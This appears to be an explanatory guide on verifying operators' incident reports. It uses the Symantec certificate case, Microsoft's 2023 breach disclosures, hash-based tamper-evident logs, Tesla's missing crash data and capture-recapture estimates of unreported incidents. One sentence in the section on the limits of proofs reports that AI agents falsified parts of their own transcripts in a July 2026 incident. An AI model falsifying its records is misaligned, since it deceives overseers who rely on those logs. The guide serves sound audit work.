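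Google then started from the records and checked them against the report. It found several more questionable certificates using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work", Google's Ryan Sleevi wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). On 6 October, Google passed them to the other companies that decide which certificate authorities browsers and devices trust. Symantec reopened its investigation on 8 October, and on 12 October it announced 164 more wrongly issued certificates, for domains belonging to 76 owners. It separately disclosed thousands of test certificates for domains that nobody had registered.

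Symantec first listed 3,073 of these certificates and cut the figure to 2,548 a day later. Google's post gives 2,458, but it appears to have transposed two digits, since Symantec's own report has 2,548 and a Mozilla employee noted the same number at the time. Anyone who relied on Google alone, reasonably assuming that the outside party was more reliable, would have copied the mistake.

The fair comparison is between counts of certificates for domains that belonged to someone else, which rose about eightfold, from 23 to 187. Comparing the full total of 2,735 with the original 23 would exaggerate the underreporting, because most of the added certificates were for unregistered domains. Industry rules had allowed ordinary certificates for such domains until April 2014, and Symantec failed to update its testing policy when the rules changed. These certificates were still violations, but they could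 not be used against an existing site.

Outsiders also checked the new lists. Wilson (2015), in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, opened a discussion on a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Rob Stradling of Comodo, a rival authority, pointed out there that the list said to contain 164 certificates had 187 rows, three of them duplicates, leaving 184. Nobody in the discussion explained the gap, but the list probably combined the 164 new certificates with the original 23, which would make 187. Stradling's later messages show that the original google.com entry was on the list. If so, the real error was the three duplicates.

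A more serious discrepancy concerned Symantec's assurance that the test certificates had never left its laboratories. One participant found a listed certificate on a working Australian website. Stradling checked the list's serial numbers against his company's old web surveys, which had recorded another on a public server in June 2011 and a third in January 2013. He worked for a competitor, but he added these two certificates to the public logs so that anyone could examine them.

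Symantec replied that the owner of the Australian domain had authorised the certificate and that it did not need to be on the list. About the other two it wrote only that each was "a properly issued certificate". If that is right, these certificates do not contradict the assurance about the laboratories, but they show that Symantec's list was unreliable. Symantec described other errors when Wilson asked which certificates Firefox should block, in a separate thread on Mozilla's bug tracker, *Add Symantec Test Certs to OneCRL*. It said that some entries were false positives, some "owned" domains had been unowned, and four unexpired certificates on the "unregistered" list were for domains that had belonged to somebody.

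Symantec wrote in its October report that it had "first discovered" the problem on 18 September. That is hard to reconcile with Google's account of finding the pre-certificate, or with Symantec's own remark in the same report that it acted "upon notification". Outsiders could not test Symantec's claim that the testing tool had destroyed every private key, because the public logs contain certificates but not private keys. In response, Google and Mozilla both demanded that an outside auditor examine that claim and the protection of Symantec's internal logs against tampering. Symantec's claim that nobody had been in danger has some support, since Google said of the first pre-certificate that it had no reason to believe its users were at risk.

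The public evidence supports the conclusion that Symantec's count of 23 certificates was an error and that its claim to have searched exhaustively was unjustified. Symantec reopened its inquiry two days after Google circulated its findings and announced a much higher figure four days later. Nothing published shows that the people who wrote the report knew of the other certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record of the company's failings, offers some evidence that they did. It describes such test certificates as apparently common practice there between 2009 and 2015, so plenty of employees must have known about them. But those employees may not have known that the practice broke the rules, or that anyone was compiling a report about it. An accusation of concealment would need to be supported by messages from inside the company.

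Even an innocent error of this kind makes the next count hard to trust. Google could find the extra certificates only because they were in the logs. At that time Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, the most carefully vetted kind, so the logs showed that Symantec's list was incomplete but not how many certificates it lacked. Google then required all certificates that Symantec issued from June 2016 to support public logging. Symantec also hired the accountants Deloitte to look for more certificates missing from its list. Wilson relays, in *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs*, that Deloitte analysed about 2.18 million active certificates, reviewing the riskiest by hand and sampling the rest, though it used documents from Symantec and a scoring method that Symantec had approved. By April 2016 the lists had grown again.

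Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate management service, later told the technology news publisher TechTarget that he had found another 108 bad certificates. Browser makers eventually agreed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, after an investigation that covered many failings besides the test certificates.

### The Microsoft intrusion, 2023

The State Department noticed the 2023 break-in before Microsoft did. Its security staff saw anomalies on 15 June, and the next day a rule they had written to flag unusual mailbox access raised several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been mistaken for normal use, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. The hackers had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

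Microsoft, the operator, produced the MailItemsAccessed log behind the alerts. State could read it only because it had bought a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The log exposed the intrusion because a customer had access to it and had staff who knew what normal activity looked like.

Microsoft's statements to victims and the public received very different degrees of support.

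| What Microsoft stated | What the records showed | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers got in with forged tokens and read email through the web version of Outlook | CISA reproduced the email extraction, and analysis of the hackers' tools matched it. CISA could not reproduce the forgery without the stolen key | Confirmed, except for the forgery |
| They accessed Commerce's data on 21 June | Logs that Microsoft supplied later showed access from 6 June | Contradicted, if 21 June meant the start |
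| Three British accounts were affected | Microsoft's further investigation found more victims | Contradicted |
| There had been earlier activity in British accounts | The victims had no enhanced logs | Untestable |
| The stolen key had been in a file left by a system crash | Microsoft had found no such file containing the key | Unsupported |

The statement about the crash dump, a snapshot of a system's memory saved when it crashed, caused the most trouble. The hackers had forged their tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published on 6 September, Microsoft explained how the hackers had obtained the key. When a system crashed in April 2021, a software fault let the key into the crash dump. The dump was then moved to a less protected network, where the hackers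 had compromised an engineer's account that could reach it. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft itself and called this the most probable route.

Splitting Microsoft's explanation into separate claims shows which one it overstated. Microsoft hedged the last step, the theft, but presented the key's presence in the dump as something its investigation had found, when it had established only that the key could have been there. Outsiders could not have noticed this, because any evidence about the dump was inside Microsoft. News coverage did not help, since TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* repeated the explanation as fact and later had to add a note about Microsoft's correction.

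Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate. It told the Board this in November 2023 and said it had not decided whether to issue an update. When the Board asked about this in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the near future, and it published one on 12 March, more than six months after the original post and about four months after telling the Board about the error.

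The Board disagreed with Microsoft's position, early in the review, that the errors were "not material", and the Board's argument is stronger. A company that does not know how an intruder got in cannot know whether the same method would still work, and customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause were judging their own risk on a false premise. Microsoft did have some basis for its position. Its March update told customers that they had nothing further to do and that the investigation had found no additional impact, and Microsoft still thought operational mistakes had most likely exposed the key. The Board recommended that cloud providers be open about what they do not yet know and promptly correct significant mistakes in their public statements.

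By the standards set out above, the September post was an error that turned into a late correction. The evidence that the correction was late is unusually good because Microsoft told the Board when it had realised the mistake. Concealment is harder to establish. Microsoft knowingly left the post up, but it also volunteered the truth to a government panel that was going to publish a report, and the Board did not accuse it of trying to deceive anyone. Microsoft's best excuse for the delay is that it was still investigating (it had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft) and had no better explanation, but it could have withdrawn the unsupported claim without one.

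The Board's report should also be checked, just like the operator's. Most of its information about Microsoft's internal investigation comes from Microsoft's briefings, and many of its other sources are anonymous. Its dates are not always consistent. According to one passage, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, but the report also states that Microsoft discovered on 26 June that the hackers were using the key. The Board does not explain this order.

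Microsoft did not contest the findings at a congressional hearing on them in June 2024. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), the company's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for each of the issues the Board had raised and said that Microsoft was making cybersecurity part of its staff performance reviews. In person, he accepted responsibility at times while deflecting criticism, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024). The written acceptance covers the errors that Microsoft had earlier called immaterial, because the Board had listed the uncorrected blog post among its seven reasons for calling the company's security culture inadequate.

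## How to tell whether a record has been altered or cut short

Comparing a report with a record proves little if someone has edited the record or removed part of it. The public logs that exposed Symantec's test certificates were designed to let outsiders detect tampering, but an ordinary video file or machine log has no such protection. For those, the checker needs to know who has handled the record and to look for gaps in it.

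### Chain of custody

Suppose a safety inspector collects the memory card from a forklift that knocked over a warehouse worker. She notes the card's serial number, the time and who was present, then puts the card in a bag that nobody can open without breaking a numbered seal. Everyone who later takes the bag signs for it and records what they did with it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes a sample form for this log.

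People should handle the original as little as possible, because even switching on a device can change its data. An analyst copies the device's memory card once, using equipment that can read the card but not write to it, and does all further work on the copy.

After a few days the log might look like this.

| When | Who had the card | What they did | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:10 p.m. | Inspector | Removed it from the forklift | 0417 applied |
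| Tuesday, 5:30 p.m. | Evidence room | Stored it | 0417 intact |
| Wednesday, 9:15 a.m. | Analyst | Copied it | 0417 broken, 0532 applied |
| Friday, 11 a.m. | Company's engineer | No entry | 0532 on collection, 0588 on return |

The engineer must have opened the bag on Friday, since it came back with a different seal, but nobody recorded the reason in the log. The log also starts about two hours after the accident, and the company still had the card during that time.

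### Checking a copy by its hash

The analyst can use a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file, to find out whether the engineer changed anything. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes a hash function as one that turns documents of any length into codes of a fixed length, and for which nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same code. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest change to it gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is always 64 characters long, even for a two-hour video. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

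If the analyst hashed the card on Wednesday and gets the same code by hashing it again after the engineer returns it, the data on the card have not changed. If the codes differ, the analyst can still rely on the copy made on Wednesday, as long as that copy matches Wednesday's code. A mismatch does not show what changed or whether anyone meant to change it. The codes will differ even if a computer only updated a single date on the card when someone plugged it in.

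US federal courts accept this kind of check. Two rules of evidence, explained in the legal journal Judicature, let a party authenticate a machine-made record or a digital copy with only a qualified person's certificate. The other side can still dispute what the record means.

A hash is useless if the person who might edit the file also keeps the only copy of the code, because that person can edit the file and calculate a new code. Someone else has to hold the original code. A *hash commitment* is a hash that an operator lodges with outsiders while keeping the file itself. The code does not reveal the contents, so a company can commit itself to a confidential log months before it shows anyone the log. (This fails for very predictable files. If a file can only say "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both and see which code matches.)

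A lodged hash also helps to date a file. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes procedures designed to stop people from back-dating or forward-dating files, even if the time-stamping service colludes with them. One procedure links the hashes of successive documents into a chain so that nobody can later insert a document into the middle. A hash alone shows only that a file existed by the time someone lodged it. A file can be shown to be no older than it appears only if it contains something nobody could have known earlier, like the day's newspaper in a photograph of a hostage.

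### One code for a whole log

A busy machine adds entries to its log all day, and lodging a separate hash for each one would be tedious. A *hash tree* lets the operator lodge one code that covers all of them, such as all eight entries in a forklift's log.

1. The company hashes each entry, which gives eight codes, A to H.
2. It joins neighbouring codes and hashes each pair. A and B give AB, C and D give CD, E and F give EF, and G and H give GH.
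3. It does the same with those four codes, which gives ABCD and EFGH.
4. It hashes these two together. The result is the *root*.
5. It lodges the root with outsiders, such as the regulator and the workers' union.

Changing any entry changes its code and every code above it, including the root.

Suppose the emergency stop is the third entry, and the company wants to prove to the injured worker's lawyer that it was in the log without revealing the other seven entries. The company gives the lawyer the third entry and the codes D, AB and EFGH. The lawyer hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and combines ABCD with EFGH. If the result matches the root that the regulator holds, the entry was in the log when the company lodged the root. The company cannot make a false entry pass this check by inventing the three codes, because they would have to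 produce the root it has already lodged.

Doubling the length of the log adds only one code to this *inclusion proof*. Eight entries need three codes, and a million need about 20, since 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is just over a million. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tried the method on a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained a given event took 3 kilobytes, while a simple chain of hashes might have needed 800 megabytes.

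The root is short enough to print in a newspaper. Bayer and his co-authors suggested publishing one in an advertisement every day, because libraries in many places would keep the newspaper on microfilm and a forger would have to alter every copy.

### Proving that a log has only grown

Every new entry changes the root, so Monday's root and Tuesday's root will differ even if the company only added entries in between. An outsider who holds both can use a *consistency proof* to check whether the company also rewrote old ones.

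The easiest case is a log that had four entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was ABCD. The company supplies EFGH, the code for the four new entries, and the outsider combines the two. If the result matches Tuesday's root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the company had altered the second entry overnight, Tuesday's root would depend on a different ABCD, and the company could not find any code that combines with Monday's root to give Tuesday's.

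If the log had six entries on Monday, the root that day was the hash of ABCD and EF. The company now supplies three codes: ABCD, EF and GH. The outsider combines ABCD with EF and checks the result against Monday's root to confirm that those two codes are the ones the company committed to. The outsider then combines EF with GH to get EFGH, combines ABCD with EFGH, and checks the result against Tuesday's root. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 codes.

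Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give exact procedures for both proofs in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. (Stradling is the engineer who found errors in Symantec's lists.) Their specification covers website certificates, but they note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The specification formally replaces an earlier version but still has experimental status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards.

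A log that can only grow may conflict with privacy rules that require a company to delete old data. Crosby and Wallach's design lets the operator delete entries under a rule agreed in advance and prove that it deleted nothing else.

### What the proofs cannot show

Someone has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering can't be detected in a log that nobody examines, and that an operator who knows which entries won't be audited can alter them without being caught.

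An operator could also keep two versions of a log, showing one to the regulator and the other to the insurer, and each version would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the solution to other work. They write that, in the meantime, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the roots they have received, or prevent it by insisting that the operator publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

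Entries newer than the last lodged root have no protection. If the warehouse company lodges a root each midnight and the accident happens at 2 p.m., it has ten hours to rewrite or delete the afternoon's entries before the next one. Lodging a root every minute would leave it at most a minute.

Most importantly, a hash shows only that a record has not changed since someone lodged the hash, not that the record was true or that the system recorded everything. Crosby and Wallach accept that a user of their log could enter garbage, and that insiders may try to act without leaving an entry. If an AI agent falsifies its own transcript before anyone hashes it, as agents did with parts of theirs in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the false version will pass every later check against the hash.

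A guarantee that a file is unaltered may cover only the time since its release. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) is a ruling about missing Tesla crash data. Its official online copy carries an electronic attestation from the Government Publishing Office that nobody has altered the file since the office released it. The judge signed the order on 14 April 2025, but the attestation dates from 19 December, so it does not cover the eight months in between. It is also not evidence that the judge got the facts right.

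### Looking for gaps

Few operators lodge roots with anyone, so a checker usually has to look for missing material in the record itself. Numbered entries make this easier. If the forklift's log runs from 1 to 412 without a 377, either someone removed that entry or the machine failed to save it. But a log cut off at 390 will look complete, so the checker should also ask for the machine's current entry number. An unbroken sequence is only weak evidence that nothing is missing, because someone could have deleted an entry and renumbered the rest.

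Gaps between entries can be just as useful as evidence, but only when compared with how the machine normally logs. A forklift that logs its battery level every minute should produce 60 readings an hour, so a 20-minute gap around the time of an accident needs an explanation. A log that records only faults, though, may have no entries for days. It helps to check the same machine's log from an ordinary day, and to rule out innocent causes such as the clocks going forward.

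Comparing two records of the same events can reveal a gap that neither would reveal alone. Many machines send data to their manufacturer, which leaves a copy at each end and often a receipt showing that the transfer worked. If a forklift has a receipt for a file that the manufacturer can't find, one of the records is wrong or incomplete.

A company that hands over 40 lines from a log of 10,000 may have chosen genuine lines that give a false impression. The checker should find out who chose them, what they searched for and where, and how much they left out, and then have someone else repeat the search. The search needs the same scrutiny when the company says it found nothing, because it may have missed relevant records.

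### The missing Tesla data

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Electrek (2025), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that within about three minutes of the collision the car had packed its video and sensor data into a single file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot. The car sent the file to Tesla, received an automatic acknowledgement, and marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Data marked for deletion often remain in place until something overwrites them.

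Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, it told the court that it had already produced all the car log data it had.

The other copy was in the car's Autopilot computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how that copy was nearly lost. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computer and the car's touchscreen unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician there downloaded some data, told him it was corrupted, and later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla had to withdraw the technician's account after finding evidence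 against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, including software updates, that put the snapshot at risk. A proper custody log would have recorded whether anyone had switched it on.

The plaintiffs obtained both units in August 2024. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years copying data from Autopilot computers. By his account, Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see its contents, and he objected that this was what he would advise if he wanted to destroy evidence. He worked instead from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the file, which contradicted Tesla's claim that the car had never sent it.

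Tesla then admitted that it had held the data since before the lawsuit began, and called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It said its system normally lists each snapshot in an index under the identification number of the car's computer, then splits up the file and stores the pieces under a separate trip number. Its staff had searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent a snapshot. This account may be honest, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that the file had never arrived when it knew only that the file was not listed in its index.

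Nobody has publicly explained why the search failed. According to a law firm's summary of a Law360 report, the manager of Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he did not know how or why. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony that someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. But the judge wrote that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along. This is a guess, but all three accounts could be true if one copy or index entry disappeared while the pieces survived elsewhere.

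The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to destroy them. In her April 2025 order, Judge Beth Bloom found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce the data in time, but not enough evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data, but refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, which would have required strong proof of bad faith. In its headline, Electrek accuses Tesla of lying, which goes beyond what the judge found.

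Tesla's lawyer argued that the company would never have hidden the snapshot because it showed that McGee had time to react. This is modest evidence at best, since the plaintiffs already had the data by then and Tesla needed to present it favorably. The plaintiffs used the same data against Tesla, arguing that the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Their video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The recovered record therefore established what the car had detected, but the question of who was to blame remained open.

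In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The claims concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed evidence, but the jurors heard a great deal about the missing data. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else. It said the judge had ruled the subject irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also cited a plaintiffs' expert who told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up, though she was not on the jury.

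Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case is now before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. On 9 November, Curley reported that the company was urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

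In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman, who pieced together the timeline of the Cruise crash, says investigators can also check a small memory card behind the dashboard. It can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car, though in a proprietary format that is hard to read. He advises anyone in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer. But Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its control over crash data, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. If he is right, families in future cases may have to depend on Tesla's own search.

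## How to estimate the incidents that were never reported

Suppose a warehouse company sends the safety regulator 80 incident reports in a year, and a checker confirms every claim in them. The company could still have had 800 incidents, because checking the reports it filed doesn't reveal the incidents it left out. Estimating how many are missing requires evidence beyond those reports.

A checker can match the company's list against someone else's, use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither, or randomly sample the underlying records and look for incidents that the company should have reported. The choice mostly depends on what records exist and who will share them.

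### Matching against an outside list

The simplest method is to count how many incidents on an outsider's list the operator also reported. If an ambulance crew came to a warehouse for 50 incidents and the company reported 30 of them, it reported 60% of the incidents that needed an ambulance.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has used this method twice on hospitals, which ask staff to file an internal report when care harms a patient. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases that might involve harm. They identified 302 harmful events, from temporary injuries that needed treatment to deaths.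 HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%).

All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but their staff often did not use it. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. They reported every fall, but only 1 of the 17 events involving catheters. Administrators thought staff had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake. A hospital that relied on its reports alone could not have seen this pattern, and would have thought falls were a much larger share of its problems than they were.

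The follow-up study used a sample of 770patients who left hospital in October 2018 and had suffered 299 harmful events between them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events in 2023. The hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%, so the capture rate in the sample was between 35% and 51%.

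The two studies measured the share of events that hospitals missed in different ways. The first, which found that hospitals missed 86%, counted only events captured by incident reporting systems. The second, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, put the share at 49%, but it also counted events captured by other surveillance systems. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) takes the drop from 86% to 49% as a sign of improvement, but staff reporting may have improved much less than that.

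Hospitals may not report an event to regulators even when they capture it internally. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, and the hospitals reported 5. Two of the ten unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. In one case, staff did not report an infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspector general's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Because the sample is small, 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true reporting rate from about 12% to 62%. HHS OIG also counted events as unreported when hospitals did not know whether they had reported them.

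The accuracy of matching depends on the outside list. The physicians worked from records that hospital staff had written, so they could not count harm that nobody wrote down. They also applied their own definition of harm, and staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because the events were known side effects of treatment. That part of the gap is a disagreement about what counts as harm, and TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* relays the inspector general's finding that definitions vary widely between hospitals. The hospitals also answered about five years after the events, and some may have lost track of reports their staff had filed.

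### Estimating what is on neither list

If both lists are incomplete, you can still estimate the total number of incidents from their overlap. This method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose the operator lists 80 incidents, the regulator lists 60, and 40 are on both lists. Together, the lists contain 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different incidents. The regulator's list contains half of the operator's 80 incidents. If the regulator was just as likely to catch the incidents that the operator missed, its 60 incidents are about half of the total, so there were about 120 incidents, and about 20 are on neither list.

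| | On the regulator's list | Not on the regulator's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the operator's list | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not on the operator's list | 20 | about 20 (estimated) | about 40 |
| Total | 60 | about 60 | about 120 |

The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Call the unknown total N, the lengths of the two lists n1 and n2, and the number of matches m. The second list contains a share m / n1 of the first list's incidents and a share n2 / N of all incidents. If those shares are equal, then

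N = n1 × n2 / m

Here that is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120, so the operator reported about two thirds of its incidents. Chance makes this estimate imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 105 to 134 incidents, so the number on neither list could be as low as 5 or as high as 34.

With short lists the formula tends to overestimate. Suppose the lists have 8 and 6 incidents and 2 match, which gives a total of 24. One match fewer would have doubled the estimate to 48, but one match more would have cut it only to 16, so bad luck in one direction costs more than in the other. If nothing matches, the formula means dividing by zero. A common correction, known as Chapman's estimator, adds one to each count and takes one off at the end:

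N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This formula gives 20 instead of 24 with two matches, and 30.5 instead of 48 with one match. On the longer lists the estimate barely changes, from 120 to 119.5 (81 × 61 / 41 − 1).

### What can go wrong with the estimate

Both lists need the same scope and definitions. Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the checker overlooks 10 of the 40 matches, the estimated total rises from 120 to 160, and the estimated number on neither list rises from 20 to 50. Treating two separate incidents as one lowers both estimates.

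The lists must also be independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one does not make it more or less likely to be on the other. If a regulator copied all 60 of its entries from the operator's 80 reports, every entry would match, the formula would give 80 × 60 / 60 = 80, and the operator would seem to have reported everything. Less obvious links also make the estimate too low, though by less. For example, two databases of AI incidents compiled from the same news coverage would share many entries.

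Lists can overlap more than chance would predict, even if the people who keep them never communicate, because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose there were 200 incidents, of which 60 were easy to notice and 140 were hard to notice. Each list includes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so each has 68 entries. About 50 entries match, nearly all from the first group. The formula gives a total of about 92, which suggests that only about 6 incidents are on neither list, when the true number is 114. Splitting the incidents by severity or type and estimating each group separately helps, but only if the checker knows which differences affect whether an incident is listed.

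The estimate will instead be too high if people complain to the regulator only when the company has ignored them, because few incidents will then appear on both lists. For most incidents, though, whatever gets them onto one list tends to get them onto the other, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

### Workplace injuries in six US states

*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) compared two lists of injuries at private workplaces from 1998 to 2001. One came from a federal survey that employers fill in from their own injury logs. The other came from each state's records of paid claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees. The comparison included only injuries serious enough to qualify for both lists, which in most of the states meant more than three days off work.

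To match the lists, they compared details such as the employer's name, the worker's surname and the date of injury. Entries that agreed on eight details counted as the same injury, and these accounted for at least 90% of the matches. Software ranked the remaining possible matches, and two people judged whether each pair was the same injury.

In Minnesota, the employers' survey counted 117,154 injuries when scaled up from the employers surveyed. The compensation records had 112,251, and 75,916 injuries were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 173,200, but the two lists together contain only about 153,500, so roughly 19,700 injuries were on neither. Across the six states, about 69,000 injuries were on neither list. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in those states, and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000.

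Boden and Ozonoff considered these estimates too low because the lists were probably not independent. In some workplaces, the same person fills in the survey and files the compensation claims. An injury the worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either list. Some employers also wrongly assume that they need not log an injury that does not qualify for compensation.

They therefore repeated the calculation with different *odds ratios*, which measure how strongly being on one list is associated with being on the other. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. A ratio of 3 means the odds that an injury has a compensation claim are three times as high for injuries the employer logged as for those it did not. In the example of 80, 60 and 40, a ratio of 3 triples the number on neither list from 20 to 60, and a ratio of 5 raises it to 100. For the six states, a ratio of 5 raised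 the estimate of injuries missing from the employers' survey to more than 610,000. In New Mexico, the estimated share of injuries on at least one list fell from 84% to 57%.

The two lists alone are not enough to measure how far they depend on each other, so choosing the right ratio requires other data. A population survey in Oregon provides a partial check. It suggested that workers had claimed compensation for 61% of injuries in 2002, while the two-list estimate was 77% assuming independence and 61% with a ratio of 5. The match at a ratio of 5 may be partly luck, because the survey included minor injuries, for which workers are probably less likely to claim, and its figure for the previous year was 54%.

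Boden's later study of California, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, tested which assumption affected the estimates most. Assuming 10% more matches than he had found raised the estimated capture rates by at most 3 percentage points. Raising the odds ratio from 1 to 3 lowered the compensation system's estimated rate by 14 to 16 points, from about 77%. Careful matching is still necessary, but a checker with limited time would do better to look for a third source. Boden suggests asking workers directly, since employers never learn of some injuries.

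### Checking a random sample of records

The overlap method works if just one of the lists includes every incident with the same probability, however biased the other list is. A checker with access to the underlying records can create such a list by picking records at random, so that an incident's chance of being picked doesn't depend on how serious or embarrassing it was.

Fisheries off British Columbia have used a system like this since April 2006. Boats there have quotas for many species, including ones they catch by accident. A crew fishing for halibut also needs quota for any yelloweye rockfish it hooks, so it has a reason to throw the rockfish overboard and leave them out of the logbook. *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) describes how the authorities check for this on boats that use hooks or traps.

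1. The skipper logs how many fish of each species the crew caught each time it hauled in its gear, including any it threw back.
2. Cameras film every haul, and sensors on the winches record where and when it happened. A skipper can take a human observer instead, but few do.
3. Independent contractors count and weigh the fish when the boat unloads.
4. Within two weeks, reviewers choose about 10% of the trip's hauls at random, and at least one. They count the fish in the footage and compare their counts with the log.
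5. If the counts agree within a set tolerance, the log becomes the official record for the whole trip. If they do not, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the footage and for an observer on the next trip.

The video shows what went overboard during the haul but not what the crew disposed of later, so the dockside count is a separate check against the log. The penalties also give skippers a reason to log accurately, because failing the audit can cost them much more than the usual review of part of the video. Fishers who helped design the system said that passing was hard even for an honest skipper, so few would risk understating their numbers.

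In the year to March 2009, reviewers watched 12% of all hauls, and their rockfish totals matched the logs well. Stanley and colleagues also scaled up the reviewed hauls to estimate the fleet's whole catch. The estimate was close to the official total, which they took as evidence that unreported dumping was negligible. The estimate alone does not prove this, because its margin of error was about 30% either way, and the haul-by-haul agreement is better evidence.

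Skippers could still cheat within the tolerances. Stanley and colleagues give the example of leaving 5% of the fish out of the log and dumping another 5% before unloading. Reviewers also had no footage for 6% of trips, because equipment had broken or, in earlier years, because crews had forgotten to switch it on. Bad light or slime on the lens made some individual hauls unwatchable. All of these problems can happen by accident on a fishing boat, but they would also help a dishonest crew. The study recommended looking for repeat offenders among the crews whose trips reviewers could not check.

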